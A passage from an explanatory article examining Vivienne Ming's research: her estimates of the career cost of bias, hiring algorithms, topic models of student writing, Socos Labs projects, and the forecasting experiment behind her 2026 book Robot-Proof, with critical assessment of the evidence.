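With tuition of $20,000 and a salary of $100,000, for example, this comes to $720,000. Ming estimated $500,000 to $1,000,000 over a lifetime, and the $750,000 that MIT Sloan reports is the midpoint of that range. MIT Sloan describes the result as the degree a José needs to get the same job, but Ming's article is about promotion.

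She applied the method to other groups. The published figures, including those in PinkNews' *A scientist has worked out the true cost of being LGBT* (2016), do not always agree.

| Group | Estimated lifetime tax | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Women in US technology jobs | $100,000–$300,000 | HR Magazine, Anderson, MIT Sloan |
| Women in technology in East Asia | $800,000–$1.2 million | HR Magazine |
| Women in technology in Hong Kong or Singapore | $800,000–$1.5 million | Anderson |
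| Gay men in England or the UK | £38,000 | Anderson, PinkNews |
| Gay men in the UK | £54,000 | MIT Sloan |
| Gay professionals in the UK | $70,000 | HR Magazine |

The £54,000 is probably a currency error, since Anderson converts £38,000 to $54,000. The $70,000 matches neither figure. None of these accounts explains how Ming identified gay men from professional profiles.

Ming wrote that her method was "only approximative and not a formal experiment". She appears never to have published a full version that gives the model, the other variables it controlled for and the margins of error. Socos Labs' page on the research, *Inclusive Economies*, links to her magazine article and to a separate StartOut study of LGBT founders, but not to a technical paper on the tax.

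The missing details matter because Joes and Josés may differ in age, location, immigration status or place of education, all of which can affect promotion. The comparison is also awkward because Ming excluded men listed as Joseph, so she compared a nickname with a full name. Some of the Joes may be Josés who, like Zamora, changed what they called themselves.

If Gild's score was partly based on prestigious jobs, it may also have underrated the Josés whom employers had overlooked, which would hide some of the bias. Ming's dollar figures include the cost of the extra degrees but not the higher pay or better work that a degree may bring. The true tax could be larger or smaller than her estimates, though they agree in direction with the résumé experiments.

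Her global estimate has even less support. She told PinkNews that the tax may cost the world economy $4 trillion to $5 trillion a year, but gave no calculation.

### Whether algorithms reduce hiring bias

Ming presented Gild's software as a remedy for this kind of bias. Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician and data scientist, argued on her blog mathbabe in 2013 that hiring algorithms could make it worse. Their defenders compared them to blind auditions, in which musicians play behind a screen and the judges consider only the sound. O'Neil replied that many algorithms look for people who resemble those who succeeded before. If a company used to favour arrogant men, she argued, the model would too, and managers would think its choices objective.

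O'Neil's example was another company, Knack, but Gild's software did both of the things she described. It rated programmers' published code, which is fairly close to a blind audition, and scored them by the habits of programmers at prestigious companies, which is closer to looking for previous winners. The danger is that if most of the manga site's readers were men, even a small boost for visiting it would favour men. Evolv left applicants' distance from work out of its scores because neighbourhoods differ in their racial make-up, but Ming preferred to include everything, which offered no such protection.

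Amazon ran into this problem with an experimental résumé screener, which it later scrapped. The company had trained it on ten years of applications, and it learned to penalise résumés that mentioned women's colleges or women's clubs, according to OnLabor's *What's the deal with algorithmic discrimination*. Emilio Castilla, author of *The Meritocracy Paradox* (2025), warns in a commentary for MIT Sloan that such systems are also harder to challenge than a manager, because their rankings seem neutral.

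The design of a hiring algorithm can change who gets interviewed. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) used records of applications for professional jobs at a Fortune 500 company to compare ways of choosing whom to interview. A conventional algorithm picks the applicants with the best predicted results. The paper's algorithm adds a bonus for uncertainty, so that the company sometimes interviews people from groups it knows little about.

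Suppose the model gives one applicant a 60% chance of success, plus or minus 2 points, and another from a rarely hired group a 55% chance, plus or minus 15 points. The conventional algorithm chooses the first for an interview. An algorithm that looks at the upper end of each range chooses the second, because 70% is higher than 62%. The company then learns something new from the interview, and the margin for similar applicants shrinks.

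Li and colleagues found that their algorithm chose a better and more diverse group of candidates than the company's recruiters did. The conventional algorithms also improved on the recruiters' hiring rate but selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants. The main measure of quality was whether the company hired the people it interviewed, so any bias among its interviewers remains in the results.

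WorkRise's *If left unchecked, algorithmic decisionmaking could perpetuate workplace bias* draws a similar distinction between systems that copy biased data and systems designed to widen the pool of applicants. Gild widened the pool in one way, by searching for people who had not applied. Ming told KALX that Facebook and Google were testing the software to find diverse, equally qualified candidates they could not find themselves. Gild appears never to have published its scores by sex or ethnicity, which would have been the most direct test of whether the software could help them find such candidates.

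## Socos, Socos Labs and her present work

Shortly before Ming joined Gild, she and Norma Ming, a learning scientist who has taught in high schools and universities, were looking for a way to measure what students learn without giving them extra tests. They used the posts that students were already writing on the discussion forums of online courses.

### Predicting grades from class discussions

In *Visualizing and Assessing Knowledge from Unstructured Student Writing*, the Mings tried to predict final grades in an undergraduate introductory biology course and a graduate economics course. The courses lasted five or six weeks and set at least two compulsory discussion questions a week, according to Cognitive Systems' *NIPS 2012 Workshop on Personalizing education with machine learning* (2012), a research blog's report on their talk.

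Some teaching software relies on a detailed map of the concepts in a subject. Many subjects have no such map, so the Mings used topic models, which find groups of related words in a collection of texts without anyone labelling the texts first. The method works roughly like this:

1. Count how often each word appears in each piece of writing, ignoring the order of the words.
2. Find the topics. A topic is a list of probabilities, one for every word in the vocabulary, and words that tend to appear in the same posts get high probabilities in the same topic.
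3. Describe each piece of writing as a mixture of topics.
4. Learn which mixtures go with which grades, and use that to predict the grades of other students.

The simpler of their two models, probabilistic latent semantic analysis, uses this formula:

P(w | d) = Σ_k P(w | k) P(k | d)

Here P(w | d) is the probability of word w in document d, P(w | k) is its probability in topic k, and P(k | d) is the share of the document that belongs to topic k. Suppose "allele" has a probability of 0.04 in a genetics topic and 0.001 in an ecology topic. In a text that is 70% genetics and 30% ecology, its probability is 0.7 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.001 = 0.0283, or about 28 in every thousand words. The program starts with only the word counts and adjusts both sets of probabilities until they fit those counts.

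The second model, hierarchical latent Dirichlet allocation, arranges the topics in a tree, with general vocabulary at the root and specialised vocabulary on the branches. It can therefore distinguish a student who writes about cells in general terms from one who also uses the specialised terms of respiration.

Both models predicted final grades significantly better than chance, and the hierarchical one did better. Predictions also improved as the models received more weeks of posts. The Mings plotted the posts on a two-dimensional map, coloured by date or by the author's final grade, to help teachers see patterns in a discussion.

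Beating chance is a fairly low bar. If 50 students in a class of 100 get a B, guessing B for everyone is right half the time. A model that is right 60% of the time beats that guess but still predicts the wrong grade for 40 students. Topic models also ignore word order, so they can barely distinguish "plants get their mass from air, not soil" from the same sentence with "air" and "soil" swapped. They can detect that a student uses the course's vocabulary, but a student can use that vocabulary and still be wrong.

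In *Analyzing Online Learning Discourse using Probabilistic Topic Models*, Sun, Lyu and colleagues cite the Mings' work as an early use of topic models in education. They tested whether such topics make sense to human readers, using 149 posts about light by a class of 22 nine- and ten-year-olds. One topic, on snow and the colour white, dominated the first week, when an early spring snowfall had prompted the children to ask why snow is white. Two people rated 30 posts, and their ratings agreed closely with the program's, scoring 0.87 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Those 30 were the posts the program had matched most strongly to its topics, so agreement on the rest would probably be lower.

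### From Socos to Socos Labs

The Mings' company Socos applied this kind of modelling to education. It also made Muse, an app that asked parents questions about their young children and suggested activities to do together. Showing that such an app works would require evidence that parents' answers predict something about a child's development, and that children who do the activities fare better than similar children who don't. The forum research cannot provide either, because it concerned adult students and their course grades.

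Socos Labs has a wider remit, covering education, work and health, and gives its results away. It describes itself on its website as a think tank and a for-profit LLC (limited liability company), with a non-profit sister organisation, the Socos Foundation. Locklin calls it philanthropic and reports that Ming puts nearly all her yearly income from writing and speaking into the research. Her Socos Labs page also offers companies a day of consulting.

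These descriptions are compatible, since the owner of a for-profit company can spend its income on free research. That spending is harder to check than a charity's, because American charities generally have to publish financial returns and private LLCs do not.

Locklin describes the work as using AI on problems that nobody else seems able to fix, and gives no formal procedure for choosing them. The choice appears to depend largely on Ming's own interests and, for diabetes, on her family.

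### Diabetes, bipolar disorder and refugees

People with Type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar, so they have to figure out how much to take. Ming began working on this problem when doctors diagnosed her son with the disease. In *Becoming Robot-Proof*, an excerpt from her 2026 book, she recalls that she and Norma brought the hospital 15,000 measurements, but the staff asked for 15 because their form could hold no more. She then built Jitterbug, a system that predicts the best insulin dose.

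UC San Diego credits her with "the first AI for Type 1 diabetes", and she made a similar claim to Kalb. As stated, the claim is wrong. In the early 1990s, Steen Andreassen, Roman Hovorka and colleagues developed the Diabetes Advisory System, which used a network of probabilities to predict blood sugar and recommend insulin doses. Ming says she started in AI in 1999. She may mean something narrower, such as the first system of a particular type, but she doesn't specify one in either interview. Her Socos Labs page makes the more defensible claim that she invented Jitterbug.

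Ming also says she has built a system that predicts manic episodes in people with bipolar disorder weeks in advance, and another that has reunited orphaned refugees with their extended families. The evidence for both comes from Ming herself. Her Socos Labs page lists five scientific publications, none of them about diabetes, bipolar disorder or refugees. Three are about how the brain or a model codes natural signals, one is about facial expressions and one is about student writing.

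For the bipolar system, the most useful missing number is the rate of false alarms. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients will have a manic episode in the next three weeks, and the system catches 16 of them. If it also wrongly flags 10% of the other 980, it raises 98 false alarms, and only 16 of its 114 warnings (14%) are right. A doctor who changed a patient's medication because of such a warning would usually be treating someone who was not about to become manic. The refugee project should be easier to verify, because relatives or a DNA test can confirm a match, and even a simple count of confirmed reunions would help.

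Ming's published experiments on hearing only simulated a cochlear implant, but Fortune's *AI's cyborg problem* (2026) credits her with one of the first learning AI systems embedded in an implant.

### Posts in 2026

INSEAD's biography lists Ming's current posts as executive chair of Socos Labs and chief scientist of Possibility Sciences, where she develops systems that combine the intelligence of groups of people and machines. Possibility Sciences is probably another name for the Possibility Institute, or closely linked to it, because she holds the same post at both and their work overlaps.

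Ming told Kalb in March 2026 that her team at the Possibility Institute was building AI systems that trace how discoveries in distant fields have combined to produce breakthroughs or failures. The team wants to predict where the next useful combination will occur. One way to test this would be to give the system only what people knew in, say, 1990 and see whether it ranks the next decade's breakthroughs above combinations that failed. Ming called the project early and ambitious. She is also working on ORA, which uses psychology, economic modelling and AI to support political pluralism online.

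Her health company, Dionysus, is developing a blood test for the risk of postpartum depression. Thriving on Overload's *Vivienne Ming on hybrid collective intelligence* (August 2025) still listed it among her companies.

Her position at The Human Trust is less clear. Her publisher, Wiley, calls her the co-founder and executive chair of the organization, which it describes as a non-profit that builds large AI models for problems ranging from individual disabilities to economic inclusion. But according to her career profile, she stopped leading it in November 2025, four months before the book came out. Wiley may have used an older biography.

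### *Robot-Proof*

Wiley published Ming's *Robot-Proof*, a 288-page book for general readers, in March 2026. Ming argues that no routine skill is safe from automation, because someone can eventually build an AI that does it more cheaply. She says new jobs will not solve the problem if AI can learn them as quickly as they appear. She expects the work left for people to be what she calls ill-posed problems, where nobody yet knows the right question or the answer.

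She therefore wants schools to spend less effort on drilling known answers and more on "meta-learning", her name for the abilities that make other learning possible. These include general cognitive ability, creativity, emotional control and awareness of one's own thinking. She says children still need skills, but compares them to tools, which are of little use without a craftsman. One of her suggestions is a "failure diary", in which a child records mistakes and what came of them.

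The strongest support for her view of automation is a prediction she told Kalb she made in a 2016 talk, when "learn to code" was standard career advice. She predicted that machines would write most code within a decade. By late 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI laboratories. She was right about those laboratories and about the general direction, but AI's share of the code written at banks, manufacturers and government offices is harder to establish.

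Her case for meta-learning includes the much weaker claim that grades, test scores and degrees "simply aren't predictive of employability and other life outcomes". In her own study of Joes and Josés, she treats a master's degree as improving a man's chance of promotion. School grades and test scores also correlate with general cognitive ability, which she lists among the qualities that do predict success. It would be more accurate to say that qualifications predict success imperfectly and leave out qualities that matter.

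### The forecasting experiment

The book's main evidence about AI comes from an experiment on hybrid intelligence, Ming's term for what people and AI systems achieve when they work together. Small teams of Berkeley students had an hour to make ten forecasts, such as the price of oil in six months. Ming compared their forecasts with those of AI models working alone and those of Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract that pays $1 costs 70 cents, its price implies a probability of about 70%.

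Students without AI did badly. They relied on instinct or whatever they had seen online that morning, according to Slashdot's *Is AI Cannibalizing Human Intelligence?*, which summarises an essay Ming wrote for the *Wall Street Journal*. Even the smallest AI model easily beat the best of these students. On the podcast Into the Impossible, Ming said that models working alone performed roughly in line with their scores on standard benchmarks. The large models still did worse than the market.

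Teams that used AI behaved in three ways. Most were "automators", who asked the AI for an answer and submitted it. "Validators" used it to confirm what they already believed, and did worse than the AI alone. A small group, whom Ming calls "cyborgs", argued with the AI. They proposed ideas, asked for counter-arguments and revised their forecasts when it produced evidence against them. These teams beat the best people and the best models, and roughly matched the market. It made little difference whether they used a leading model or a small open-source one.

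Ming reasonably calls the experiment a pilot in her paper, *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026), but she has drawn some large conclusions from it in interviews. She told UC San Diego that about 10% of the Berkeley students became cyborgs and told Kalb that 5 to 10% of teams did. Fortune reports 5 to 10% as her estimate for the general population, but a sample of students from one selective university cannot establish that figure.

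Luck can also have a large effect on the result when there are only ten forecasts. Suppose the market gives each of ten events a 70% chance and a team gives each 80%. A common way to score a forecast is to square its distance from the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. The team does better than the market by 0.05 on each event that happens (0.04 against 0.09) and worse by 0.15 on each that doesn't (0.64 against 0.49). Overall, the team wins by 0.1 if eight events happen and loses by 0.1 if seven do. A single event can therefore decide whether the team appears to have beaten the market, and adding more teams does not remove that luck if they all answer the same ten questions.

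Ming found that curiosity, fluid intelligence, intellectual humility and perspective-taking best predicted who would become a cyborg. She told Kalb that IQ did not, which is puzzling because IQ tests are designed partly to measure fluid intelligence, the ability to reason through unfamiliar problems. People with these traits might also forecast better however they used AI, in which case the arguing would be a sign of a good forecaster and only partly a cause of the good forecasts.

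A second test comes closer to separating the two. Ming retrained a small open-source model to ask questions and withhold answers. The students hated it, but twice as many became cyborgs. This suggests that an AI system's design can change how people use it. The size of the effect is uncertain in a pilot, since a rise from, for example, 4 students in 40 to 8 in 40 could easily happen by chance.

The brain recordings are the weakest part of the evidence. Ming used scalp electrodes (an electroencephalogram, or EEG) to measure gamma activity, a fast electrical rhythm she treats as a sign of mental engagement. She reports that it fell by about 40% when students simply passed on the AI's answers, but she told UC San Diego that she had put the EEG on "a couple" of the automators. If she meant that literally, the 40% figure comes from two people. Muscles in the face and scalp also produce signals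 in the same frequency range, so a student who relaxed their jaw could also show a drop.

Even a reliable drop would show only that people think less while copying an answer, as expected. Ming worries more that years of such use will weaken people's ability to think, and she acknowledges that such a decline is slow. Testing this would require following the same people for a long time.

An earlier experiment partly supports her emphasis on the user. In *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024) found that how much people benefit from AI depends on their ability and on how accurately they judge it. Knowing one's limits is close to what Ming calls intellectual humility. The study also found that AI helped people with low initial ability more, which would narrow the gap, whereas Ming predicts a widening gap between those who become sharper through AI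 and those who come to depend on it. Both could be right, because the study measured immediate performance and Ming's prediction is about people's skills over time.

Ming ran the experiment in 2025, and AI forecasting has improved since then, so the cyborgs' advantage needs retesting. A student who could correct the models in that experiment may have much less to add to a current model.

### The case against building AI only for autonomy

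Ming told UC San Diego that "AI optimized only for autonomy is a dead end for humanity." She argues that companies measure progress mostly by what a model can do alone, and that the resulting models make it easy to hand over a whole task, which most people do. They then get less practice at thinking and miss the better results that cyborgs achieve. Ming wants companies to build in "productive friction" by designing systems that challenge their users and sometimes hold back the answer. She accepts that such systems would score worse on today's benchmarks.

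She uses AI this way herself. While writing the book, she gave the AI her draft chapters and told it to act as a lifelong enemy who had found every mistake she had ever made.

One reply is that the advantage of human-machine teams may be temporary. In chess, people working with computers could beat the best programs for some years after computers overtook human champions. The programs kept improving, and a human partner now adds little. If forecasting follows the same pattern, productive friction will still exercise the user's mind but no longer improve forecasts.

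A stronger reply is that people often need a correct answer more than they need the exercise. Parents choosing an insulin dose at three in the morning do not want a Socratic dialogue, and Ming valued Jitterbug because it handled more data than a person could. She largely accepts this. In *Robot-Proof* she asks who would want to die of a diagnosable disease "just to keep humans in the loop", and she thinks machines should take over exhausting farm work. She objects to making autonomy the only goal, so the disagreement is mainly about which tasks people benefit from doing themselves. Education is her best case, because a student who hands in an AI's essay has missed the purpose of the assignment.

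For work where the result matters most, her own experiment suggests that productive friction could leave most users worse off. Doubling the share of cyborgs from 10% to 20% still leaves 80% of users with a model that will not give them an answer. Students without AI did far worse than the AI alone, so those users might have made better forecasts by copying an AI's answers. A fair test would therefore report the average result for everyone who used the questioning model, including those who never became cyborgs.
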